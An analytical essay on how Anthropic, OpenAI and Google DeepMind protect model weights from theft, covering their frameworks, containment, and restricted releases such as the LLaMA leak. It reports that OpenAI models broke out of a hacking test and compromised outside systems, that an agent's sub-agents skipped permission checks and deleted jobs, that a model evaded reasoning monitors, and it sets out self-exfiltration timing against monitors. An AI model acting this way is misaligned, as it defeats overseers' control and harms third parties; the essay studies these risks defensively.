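Some of Anthropic's risk ratings would still hold if the model were stolen, because they depend on what the model cannot do. Anthropic explicitly argued that its weaker models, which it keeps under ASL-2, add little catastrophic risk even if attackers have full access to them. It rated the risk from automated research as very low because Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate the necessary work, and a stolen copy would initially have the same limits. It rated the risk from new weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, for similar reasons.

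This protection lasts only while the models remain limited. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one set of internal research tasks. At 0.6, Anthropic could no longer use the test to rule out that a model had the ability of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic surveyed 16 technical staff, and none thought the model could probably replace such a researcher within three months. They said it struggled to manage long, ambiguous tasks and to set priorities. The rating was therefore reasonable in February, but it depended increasingly on judgement.

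The rating for known weapons, very low but not negligible, is different because it depends on safeguards. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4.6 would significantly help an inexperienced attacker. It listed eight ways such a person might get lasting help, one of which is withheld from the public version. In one scenario, the attacker steals the weights for private use. In another, someone else steals them and distributes a version without safeguards.

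Anthropic considered both thefts less likely than the use of a publicly known jailbreak. It argued that stealing the weights would be very challenging for "the majority of attackers", a group that excludes states and insiders with access. It published no estimate of how often those states and insiders might succeed. It added that a thief who wanted to distribute the model would have to make it generally available without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down. That is a weak barrier, since Anthropic cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

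The public argument for this rating therefore does not appear to account for a state that steals the model and later loses control of it. A state that keeps its copy secret does not affect the rating much, because the threat concerns individuals and small groups. Anthropic withheld part of the discussion, so the private version may include more.

The omission becomes more serious when Anthropic extends its rating to the whole industry, writing that the risk would still be very low if all AI developers had similar models and practices. Each additional developer gives state attackers another chance to steal a comparable model. As a hypothetical example, if ten developers each faced an independent 5% chance of theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 40% (1 − 0.95^10).

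### The concession in August 2026

The Next Web reported that Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's review of the 186-page document, summarises the appendix on weight security. Anthropic again left out sophisticated insiders and state attackers. In February, it had said only that stopping them would require more than it had achieved. In August, it added that no leading AI developer currently met that standard.

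The ten controls remained. According to the blog, Anthropic withheld caveats about six of them without identifying which six, while the February version marked withheld information beside only one. It is sensible to keep weaknesses secret because attackers read these documents, but doing so prevents outsiders from judging how well the controls work. Anthropic's policy guarantees a full outside review only if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the company has withheld enough to prevent readers from assessing its conclusions. In July, Anthropic stopped promising the complete version to all staff with ordinary clearance, and now promises it to at least 200 employees.

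Anthropic gave three reasons why protecting weights is likely to become harder, which the blog described as plausible. New computing capacity from providers with uneven security gives attackers more targets. AI models are also improving faster than defences, which makes attackers more sophisticated. Finally, theft becomes more attractive as Anthropic closes other routes to an unrestricted model, for example through stricter checks on customers or measures against distillation.

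This last reason means that deployment safeguards, which depend on the weights not being stolen, can also affect the probability of theft. A criminal group that can get unfiltered answers through a weakly protected customer account has little reason to attempt a difficult theft. If Anthropic closes that route, many groups will give up, but those with enough money and skill may try to steal the weights. Stronger filters still reduce the number of people who can misuse the model, but they also make it more important to improve security at the same time.

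Anthropic changed its ratings for other reasons. It raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from very low to low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes this to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the rating for known weapons also worsened, after Anthropic disclosed that it had run contractor traffic without its biological filters. The blog mentions possible theft by states only when describing the scope of the security measures, not in its account of the ratings.

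The ratings that depended on the models' limited ability had also become less certain. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but the blog reports that Claude had reached the top of the company's best task-based tests, which made them less useful for showing what it could not do. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code entering Anthropic's products and that AI had significantly sped up its internal research, though Anthropic did not believe the speed had doubled. As models gain these abilities, the argument that a thief would gain little becomes weaker, and Anthropic has to rely more on security that can keep out the most capable thieves.

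### Progress on the security roadmap

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets non-binding goals, with dates, for improving that security. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic accepts that missing these goals would "reflect poorly" on the company but does not make hard commitments.

The first security goal, set in February, was to choose and start one to three moonshot projects by 1 April. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the roadmap, lists seven candidates. Several would have directly addressed theft, including continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles, confidential computing throughout a model's development, and a system in which even researchers used models without handling the raw weights.

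Anthropic chose two projects. The first was a small imitation of a highly secure research environment, with isolated networks, limited remote connections and matching physical security. The second, which was not among the original candidates, was a way to prove that an answer came from a particular set of weights. This would help Anthropic notice if an attacker had altered or replaced a model, but it would not stop anyone from copying one, so only the first project was mainly relevant to theft.

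Anthropic planned to finish the first stage of the secure environment, a list of components with cost and time estimates, by 15 May. On 5 May, it moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on more immediate improvements. Anthropic also wrote that, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. Isolation from other networks is central to RAND's SL5 and is one of the main known defences against the most capable states.

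Anthropic was more positive on 19 October, when it reported that it had broadly achieved the substance of the goal. It had built prototype environments, run work in them to measure the loss of productivity, and begun to put controls from its inventory into regular use. It also planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon. But it had not focused on the matching physical security, which the original goal included, because it gave priority to other work. The second project produced a working prototype, and Anthropic now adds a digital signature to all text its models generate internally. The signatures had already revealed one rare and harmless error.

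The main remaining security goal, "Leveling up across the board", is due on 1 July 2027. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements meant to protect its weights and training from attack. In October, it added physical security for data centres, because it is building more of its own. A majority is an awkward target because, as Anthropic explains, security depends on the weakest link, so completing most of the improvements may achieve little if an attacker can use a weakness that remains.

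A related goal, due on 1 January 2027, is to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. This could help with insiders, whom ASL-3 leaves out, and with self-exfiltration. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident that shows the need for such records. An employee whom the automated monitoring did not cover gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic noticed because of the deletion. It believed the agent had made a mistake, but had no monitoring record to confirm this. An agent that copied files would not have left such an obvious sign. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, but at the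 time of the report its monitoring still did not cover all sensitive use.

Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". It expects to have completed most of its goals by then, including the moonshots and the central records. It does not list the broad security improvements among them, and their deadline is several months later. If both estimates are right, Anthropic could have a model for which it recommends protection against leading states before it has finished strengthening its current defences.

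## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires security controls for every model above a certain level of capability and describes them at some length, but it does not specify which attackers they must keep out. Anthropic publishes a list of the attackers it does not expect to stop, but OpenAI's framework does not include one. The framework covers only severe harm. By OpenAI's definition, an event is that severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

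### Which version applies

Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, still appears to be in force, although OpenAI has promised to change it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the framework's highest level of hacking ability. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to "evolve" the framework but did not include a new text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the promise as a rewrite. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the highest level, and linked to the 2025 framework. The company's November ratings used the same levels.

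In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) wrote at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

### The High and Critical levels

The Preparedness Framework tracks three areas of ability and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical model could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Every High model needs security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard, and the table's last column lists the other safeguards the framework requires.

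| Area | High | Critical | Other safeguards required at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process without human help | Against misuse, before outside release |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Against misuse, before outside release; against misaligned behaviour, before large-scale internal use |
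| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 | None |

The third row is unusual because security is the only safeguard the framework requires for a High model in AI research. OpenAI reasons that self-improvement may be starting at this point, so its investments in safety research and security should be well advanced before a model reaches Critical. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model at this level it has released outside the company. OpenAI also rated that model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry.

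### Where development and release depend on security

For High models, the framework requires "appropriate security controls as they are developed", so the duty begins before release. But the framework does not explain what OpenAI must do if the controls fall short during training. Its review procedure mainly concerns deployment. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, can recommend deployment, ask for more tests or find the safeguards insufficient. The chief executive or a delegate then decides and may accept the remaining risk, though the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's 2025 policy was stricter about security shortfalls during training, because it required a pause in training and, as a last resort, deletion of the weights.

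At the Critical level, OpenAI has to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying them would not be enough, because another passage requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks during development. The 2025 text does not contain the Critical standard, which OpenAI expected to add in an update before any model reached that level.

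OpenAI was still deciding what Critical security meant while it was developing Astra, a model that needed it. In August, it applied its strictest security requirements to work on Astra and kept many jobs paused until they met the requirements, while others continued. It announced further safeguards when it confirmed the model's Critical rating. Two days later it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards. If OpenAI had written the standard in 2025, it would have been harder to fit to what the company could achieve in a few weeks.

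### What the High standard contains

The High standard is a list of practices. OpenAI must study likely attacks, use several layers of defence and restrict access to people who need it for their jobs. It must also check its suppliers, keep security staff on call around the clock and hire outside auditors. The 2025 text makes a second person's approval optional, saying that access "may require additional approvals". The newer governance framework lists approval by several people as a control on weights, along with encryption, logging and inspections of the buildings that house the machines.

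Both documents refer to security standards that many ordinary companies use, such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2. An audit under these standards can confirm that a company has suitable controls and follows them, but not that the controls would stop a foreign intelligence service. Neither document uses RAND's security levels or mentions attackers working for a state. The Preparedness Framework refers only to "external and internal adversaries".

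On paper this is broader than Anthropic's standard, since it makes no exception for employees with access to the weights, but it is also much harder to test. Habryka could argue that Anthropic was breaking its promise because the promise covered corporate espionage teams. Nobody could make that argument against OpenAI, which has promised to guard against adversaries in general without claiming that it would stop any particular kind. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar objection to the safeguards as a whole, arguing that they come without a level of assurance and so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". For security that is a little too harsh, because an auditor can check whether OpenAI has adopted the listed practices. However, the auditor cannot check whether those practices are good enough, because the framework does not define how much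 security is enough.

The framework contains no concession about state attackers, but this is not reassuring. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that no leading developer could yet stop such attackers, and neither of OpenAI's two frameworks claims otherwise.

### If a rival proceeds without safeguards

OpenAI may reduce its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

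The framework does not make clear whether security controls count as safeguards here. It lists the two separately in some passages and uses "safeguards" for both in another. The argument for relaxing security controls would be that a thief gains little from stealing a guarded model if an equally dangerous one is freely available. That could hold for biological misuse, where the main worry is how many people can get help. The argument is weaker for AI research, because a rival with a good model of its own could still use OpenAI's to go faster.

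If a rival stole a High model from OpenAI and released it without filters, OpenAI's own security failure could become a reason to loosen the safeguards on its hosted version, because the clause covers systems that another developer might "develop or release". The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but after a public leak OpenAI could plausibly argue that its filters no longer made much difference to that risk. A secret theft would probably never trigger the clause, since OpenAI could not confirm it.

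### Containment and security

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal hacking test, according to the company's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The models were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure the full danger they posed. They got around the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of what OpenAI has since published about security responds to this incident and deals mostly with containment.

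Containment limits what a model can reach and do, while weight security stops anyone from copying the model's files. The two overlap in self-exfiltration, where a model copies its own weights to an outside system. But a model can also escape containment while its weights stay on the developer's servers, by attacking outside systems over the network. The developer can then shut the model down, which it cannot do with a stolen copy.

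OpenAI uses "security" to mean both protecting model weights and containing models. Its August announcement describes security measures as ones that "limit what AI systems can access or affect", which is a definition of containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also appears under the heading "Security" and explains how the company contains models during training and testing.

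Some controls hinder both models and human intruders, and network isolation is the clearest example. OpenAI designed its new barriers so that breaking into one job or supporting service does not by itself open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. The governance framework lists restricted outgoing connections among its measures against insiders, but they would also hinder a model trying to send out its own weights. Reducing employees' permanent access rights also helps against both threats, since a model may try to use a person's credentials.

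Other controls work against theft by people or by the model itself, but not both. OpenAI's monitoring system inspects a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which look for data theft among other things. The company estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The monitoring would not catch a hacker who copies the weight files without using the model. Staff screening and building inspections help against people but do little to stop a model that is already inside the company's systems.

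Monitoring can work well against self-exfiltration if the network is slow enough. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to either establish that the alert was a false alarm or pause the work. At a hypothetical limit of 10 megabytes per second, a model could send out 36 gigabytes in that hour, less than 2% of a two-terabyte weights file. At one gigabyte per second, it could send the whole file in about 33 minutes. A low network limit would also slow down human thieves.

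Network barriers matter more as models get better at hiding their intentions, because the barriers don't require anyone to understand a model's reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra could evade monitoring of its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out the company's controls from training to public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its models without live internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job. OpenAI did not claim that its isolated environments were impossible to breach. The measures EconoTimes describes address models that escape or misbehave and misuse by customers, but none specifically addresses people stealing weights.

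Training offline would still make theft harder by removing one way to get the files out, but it protects only the copies in the offline environment. After a safety review, employees can use a model with access to the internet and company systems, and outside customers may later use it too. The servers that receive their requests and send back answers cannot be offline.

In the November system card, OpenAI made a broader claim. The passage Mowshowitz quotes states that OpenAI had strengthened its "internal safety and security posture" against malicious misuse by people and unauthorised behaviour by models, and had also strengthened its protection against distillation. "Malicious misuse" could include theft, but the passage does not specify which thieves OpenAI now expects to stop.

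### After the theft of a High model

The framework gives examples of safeguards for a model that OpenAI has rated High for both biology and cybersecurity. Most of them depend on OpenAI running the model, so they would not work if someone stole it and ran it elsewhere.

| Safeguard | Effect on the stolen copy |
|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Works at first, but the thief can remove it with further training |
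| Filtering dangerous knowledge from the training data | Continues to work in part |
| Changing the model's internal activity while it runs | None, unless the thief's software does the same |
| Monitoring use, blocking answers and closing accounts | None |
| Checking identities and limiting access to trusted users | None |
| Training the model to follow instructions and human values | Works at first, but the thief can change it |
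| Human approval, activity logs and restricted permissions | None, unless the thief adds them |
| Security controls | None on this copy, but they still protect other models |

How much protection remains after a theft depends on choices that the framework leaves to OpenAI. For each plausible route to severe harm through misuse, the company has to support at least one of three claims: that users cannot get the dangerous help, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI can meet this requirement with monitoring alone, which would leave that route unprotected if the weights were stolen. The framework does not require OpenAI to filter the training data, which is the most durable measure in the table.

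The framework's tests may also underestimate what a thief could do with a stolen model. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, which covers a thief who removes the refusals. But it adapts the tests to the access it expects people to have, and it gives a planned release of the weights as an example of when to include further training. A thief could train the model on specialist material and make it more capable than OpenAI's tests showed. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic told its testers to allow for theft and later improvement of the model. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what the model can do, which gives it a reason to leave a safety margin, but it does not connect that margin to theft in the framework.

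A stolen model with High hacking ability could help the thief carry out further thefts, including from OpenAI. The framework comes close to stating that its other safeguards depend on weight security. It warns that a model able to get past monitoring and isolation could "compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". This warning concerns the model's own behaviour, but OpenAI would also lose that ability over a stolen copy, even if the model had not evaded any safeguards.

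After a theft, OpenAI would still have some duties under its governance framework. When it accepts a model's risks, it promises to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting them might no longer hold, and theft is an obvious candidate. For models under the EU's AI Act, it also promises to reassess the risks and update its report if something has materially undermined those reasons. The update could warn regulators and other companies if OpenAI notices the theft.

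Theft does the most damage to the framework's plan for managing the risks of AI self-improvement, because security is the only safeguard it requires at High in that area. A rival developer with the stolen weights and enough chips could give its own researchers the assistant described in OpenAI's High rating. The framework would still require OpenAI to halt development if its next model reached Critical, but it would not bind the rival.

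## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind recommends a security level from RAND's scale for each dangerous ability it tracks. This makes its plan more specific than OpenAI's, which does not name the attackers its security measures should stop. But Google addresses these recommendations to the whole industry and allows itself to accept weaker security for its own models.

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April 2026, replacing version 3.0 of September 2025. Version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

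### Capability levels and security levels

The framework centers on critical capability levels (CCLs), at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if its developer takes no protective measures. Google sets each CCL by identifying the main ways a model could lead to such harm and the minimum abilities it would need. It also sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL, so that it has time to respond before a model reaches that level.

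| Critical capability level | Recommended security level | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Some of these weapons are hard to defend against, but the people who would gain most are unlikely to be highly capable thieves |
| Gives enough help with major cyberattacks to cause severe harm | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage |
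| Can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high (exploratory) | 2+ | The harm would develop slowly, and society could defend itself |
| Has substantially accelerated AI progress | 3 | A thief could advance to more powerful models, but much of the acceleration comes from the systems around the model |
| Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could quickly build far more powerful models, perhaps with no effective defence against them |

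Version 3.1 also introduced two lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. Google has not assigned a security level to either.

Levels 3 and 4 correspond to RAND's SL3 and SL4 only in their goals. Google does not adopt RAND's lists of specific measures, which RAND did not intend as a compliance standard. Google can therefore change its methods as technology develops, but outsiders cannot use the lists to check whether it has reached a level.

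Level 2+ is Google's own addition. Earlier editions recommended SL2 for misuse, as a member of GovAI's team points out in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The new level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google's examples include background checks, teams dedicated to insider risk, and exercises that simulate a well-resourced attack.

These are roughly the attackers that RAND assigned to SL3. A system at RAND's SL3 can likely stop them, but Google says only that level 2+ includes measures "designed to address" the risks they pose. Google first mentions measures to "prevent unilateral access" at level 3. Its lists are only examples, but they suggest that a developer could reach level 2+ while a single employee could still access the weights without a colleague's approval. Anthropic already requires that approval under ASL-3.

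### Why AI research gets more protection

Google weighs the possible harm against the drawbacks of security, which can slow research. It also considers whether the people who would benefit from a model could steal it, and whether society could defend itself afterwards.

For weapons, this reasoning assumes that the thief and the eventual user are the same person. An inexperienced attacker probably could not break into Google, but a criminal syndicate might steal the model and sell it, or an employee might publish it. Google acknowledges that a leak of such a model "could be highly damaging". The users' limited skills therefore justify weaker security only if more skilled thieves would not share their copies.

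For cyberattacks, Google accepts that the likely thieves include states but expects defenders to adapt "as a response to exfiltration". Defenders can't respond to a theft that nobody notices, but they can still prepare for models of similar ability, for example by using AI to find and fix software flaws. Google's argument is therefore stronger for flaws that defenders can fix quickly than for flaws in old equipment in hospitals or power plants.

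AI research is different because a thief can use the model to build others, which may then acquire the abilities covered by the other CCLs. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) warned that the uncontrolled spread of such models could make it much harder for society to manage rapid AI development. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) adds that most of the company's threat models for AI research involve well-resourced actors. Those who would gain most from the theft are therefore also among those best able to carry it out, which is the opposite of what Google assumes about weapons.

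Google recommends only security level 3 for a model that accelerates research because it expects the speed-up to come from models combined with workflows, and a thief would get only the model. Not having the workflows would limit what a criminal gang could do with it. This would matter much less to a rival AI company, which already has its own researchers, computing power and workflows.

A model reaches the acceleration CCL only when it "has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, so the model could be stolen before Google has evidence that level 3 is warranted. The alert threshold reduces this risk if Google raises its security when a model crosses it. The automation CCL depends instead on what a model can do, which Google can test earlier.

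### Why security and deployment measures are separate

Google DeepMind defines misuse as harm that people cause with "deployed or exfiltrated models". Deployment safeguards address only the misuse of deployed models, since someone who has the weights may be able to remove "any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model". Google therefore lists the protection of weights as a separate category, which covers protection against theft, unauthorised changes to a model and self-exfiltration.

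Once a model reaches a CCL for misuse, Google needs adequate security to continue developing it and adequate deployment safeguards to release it outside the company. Anthropic's 2025 policy also put security first in this way. But Google's main assessment of a new model's abilities is due only before the first outside release. Google says it tests models throughout development and applies some protections early, but it doesn't set a deadline for determining whether an unreleased model needs stronger security.

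Google also reviews deployment safeguards and security measures differently. For deployment safeguards, it must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must approve it before release. Google does not require a safety case for security measures and relies on penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, and other assessments.

This leaves a gap between the two reviews. Deployment reviewers assess how much a proposed release would increase the likelihood of harm, but someone could steal the weights whether or not Google releases the model. Reviewers could therefore approve a model because its filters are excellent without estimating how likely someone is to steal the weights and so avoid the filters.

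Google may skip the full assessment if it gives a model only to a few trusted testers and judges the remaining risk acceptable. Having fewer users reduces the opportunities for a jailbreak but does little to reduce the damage a stolen copy could do.

### Security that only one developer adopts

In 2025, Google DeepMind called security a "collective-action problem" because one company's efforts achieve much less if others do not match them. Version 3.1 of the framework describes the recommended levels as "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them. For the automation CCL, Google also says that the field as a whole must adopt level 4. Anthropic uses similar reasoning to separate its own plans from its recommendations for all leading developers.

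If a thief who fails at one company can turn to another, how much a company can achieve alone depends on how likely its rivals are to lose an equally capable model. If the thefts are independent, the benefit is:

Reduction in the chance of any theft = reduction in the company's own chance × P(no rival loses an equal model)

Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and each has a 20% chance of having its model stolen over some period. The chance of at least one theft is about 49%. It falls to about 37% if one developer reduces its own chance to 2%, and to about 6% if all three do. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that collective action can achieve far more than one developer can alone, though acting alone still has considerable value. Here, a developer acting alone achieves 64% of the reduction in risk that it would if its rivals' models were perfectly secure.

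Google's argument is stronger if thieves choose the easiest target. A state that gives up on Google might put more effort into attacking a rival, which could cancel much of the benefit of Google's security. The argument is also stronger if the main danger is a public leak, since one leaked model would give everyone access.

The argument that poor security at other companies makes Google's own security less valuable is weaker while one developer is ahead of the others. Even when developers' models are equally capable, the number of thieves matters, because if one government has secretly stolen a rival company's model, Google can still prevent a second government from getting one. The argument also doesn't apply to self-exfiltration or tampering. Poor security at another company does not make it safer for Gemini, Google's family of models, to escape, or for an intruder to alter the version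 that Google's customers use.

A better reason for Google to want collective action is that if level 4 security slows one company's research, a rival with weaker security could take the lead, and the most capable model would then be easier to steal. This supports common rules for measures that slow research substantially, but it does not justify delaying measures that barely affect it, such as requiring a second person to approve access to the weights. Google can also do more alone than most developers can, because it runs data centres that host both its own models and Anthropic's.

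The industry-wide argument affects what Google requires of itself. The framework lets Google continue developing or releasing a model at a critical capability level (CCL) if Google has reached the recommended security level or otherwise judges its security adequate. The framework's example is security that matches or exceeds the protection of similar models. The 2025 edition had the same exception.

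This exception could keep security low across the industry. If two companies protect equally capable models at SL2, each can cite the other as a reason to do no more, even if both models can automate AI research and the recommended level is 4. Companies would also be difficult to compare, since they keep many details of their security secret. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new edition as committing Google to a higher standard, but that description is too generous given the exception. The same post criticises Google for not explaining who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree, which matters here because Google's own judgement can replace the recommended level.

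### What Google has reported about Gemini

Google does not have to meet a recommended security level until a model reaches the corresponding critical capability level (CCL). In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any CCL, although it had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set of hacking tests, but it did not complete any of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish.

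Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), a May summary of that model's features and tests, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached any CCL either and that 3.5 Flash was unlikely to. It does not name a security level. These results explain why Google's framework did not yet require it to meet level 2+, but they do not show whether it had met that level.

Google was more cautious with its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September 2026, it withheld the model from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google's Fairwind Program gave vetted security specialists access without the usual guardrails. This arrangement gives defenders a head start only while attackers don't have the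 weights.

The mitigations chapter of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has headings for training, safeguards during use, account enforcement, control of AI systems and trusted access, but none that refers to weight security. This does not establish whether Google claims to meet level 2+, because the claim could appear under another heading. The report found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", which suggests that Argon had not triggered the recommendation for level 3.

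On 28 October, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced a newer model as Google's strongest, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" abilities. Such abilities make the weights more attractive to the state attackers that level 2+ does not cover.

### What would remain after a theft

The framework has no separate plan for responding to theft. Under the closest provision, Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with governments if a model at a CCL poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". This information may include the model's characteristics and test results. A stolen model could easily meet this description, and the information could help governments prepare. But Google DeepMind only "aims" to share it, and can do so only if it knows about the theft.

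Google also promises to review the framework early if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate or that the company has not followed it properly. Google may update its safety cases in response to information about incidents. These steps could improve the protection of later models but would not affect the stolen one.

As with OpenAI's plan, a stolen copy of the model would lack most of the deployment safeguards. It would also lack the monitoring that Google may use to catch a model undermining human control. Google warns that theft makes it more likely that someone will run a highly capable model "without adequate control and oversight".

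Defences outside Google would still work if the model's weights were stolen. If specialists with early access to Argon find and fix a software flaw, a thief cannot use the stolen model to exploit that flaw on the repaired systems. Kovacs reports that Argon found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. Such work supports Google's case for accepting level 2+ for cyberattacks, provided that hospitals install the fixes in time.

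Google can rely less on defences against biological weapons, some of which it acknowledges are difficult to build, but it recommends the same level of security. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends level 4 security because there may be no effective defence once a thief has the weights.

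## Restricted release: the LLaMA leak and Claude Mythos

Staged access means giving a model to vetted users first and to everyone else later, or never. Google did this when it let vetted security specialists use Gemini 4 Argon before the public could. A developer may stage access to give defenders time to fix weaknesses that the model could help attackers exploit. It may also do so to control who uses the model and for what.

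A software flaw is useful to an attacker only until someone fixes it. A model that finds flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders need longer to benefit because they have to write a fix and get people to install it. Restricted release gives defenders a head start, though a temporary one, because rival developers will eventually build models with similar abilities. A thief who takes the weights gets those abilities early, without being vetted.

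### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. According to CyberScoop, Meta described the release as an effort at "further democratizing access" to AI research, but gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) reports that the model leaked one week after Meta began taking requests. On 3 March, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan to a torrent, a download in which users pass pieces of a file to one another. Copies spread quickly, and Meta had no central source to shut down.

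The leaker reportedly left an identifying code in the files, which Analytics India Magazine describes as a way to trace leaks. Such a code may deter a careful researcher or help a company find the leaker, but it doesn't recover the files, and the torrent still worked several days later.

Meta's vetting controlled who received the weights but did not control what recipients did with them. With many recipients, even a very low rate of misconduct is enough for a leak.

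The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", The Verge reported. Researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that they had trained further to follow instructions. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article that favoured wide access to such models, reported that the Stanford team was withholding Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. The article noted the irony that people with bad intentions would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers would respect Meta's copyright.

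After the leak, a Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company aimed to share such models with researchers to help evaluate them. In July 2023, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted its licence, which allowed most commercial uses. LLaMA was far less capable than the models of 2026, so its leak is better evidence of how fast weights can spread than of how much damage a leak could do now.

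### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described a programme in which selected organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) described the purpose as giving the software industry time to prepare.

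Anthropic had already used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

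Anthropic's partners sent requests to Claude Mythos through Anthropic's own service or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Unlike Meta, Anthropic did not send its partners the weights, so an untrustworthy employee at a partner company could misuse the model but could not post its weights on a message board without breaking into the servers that ran it.

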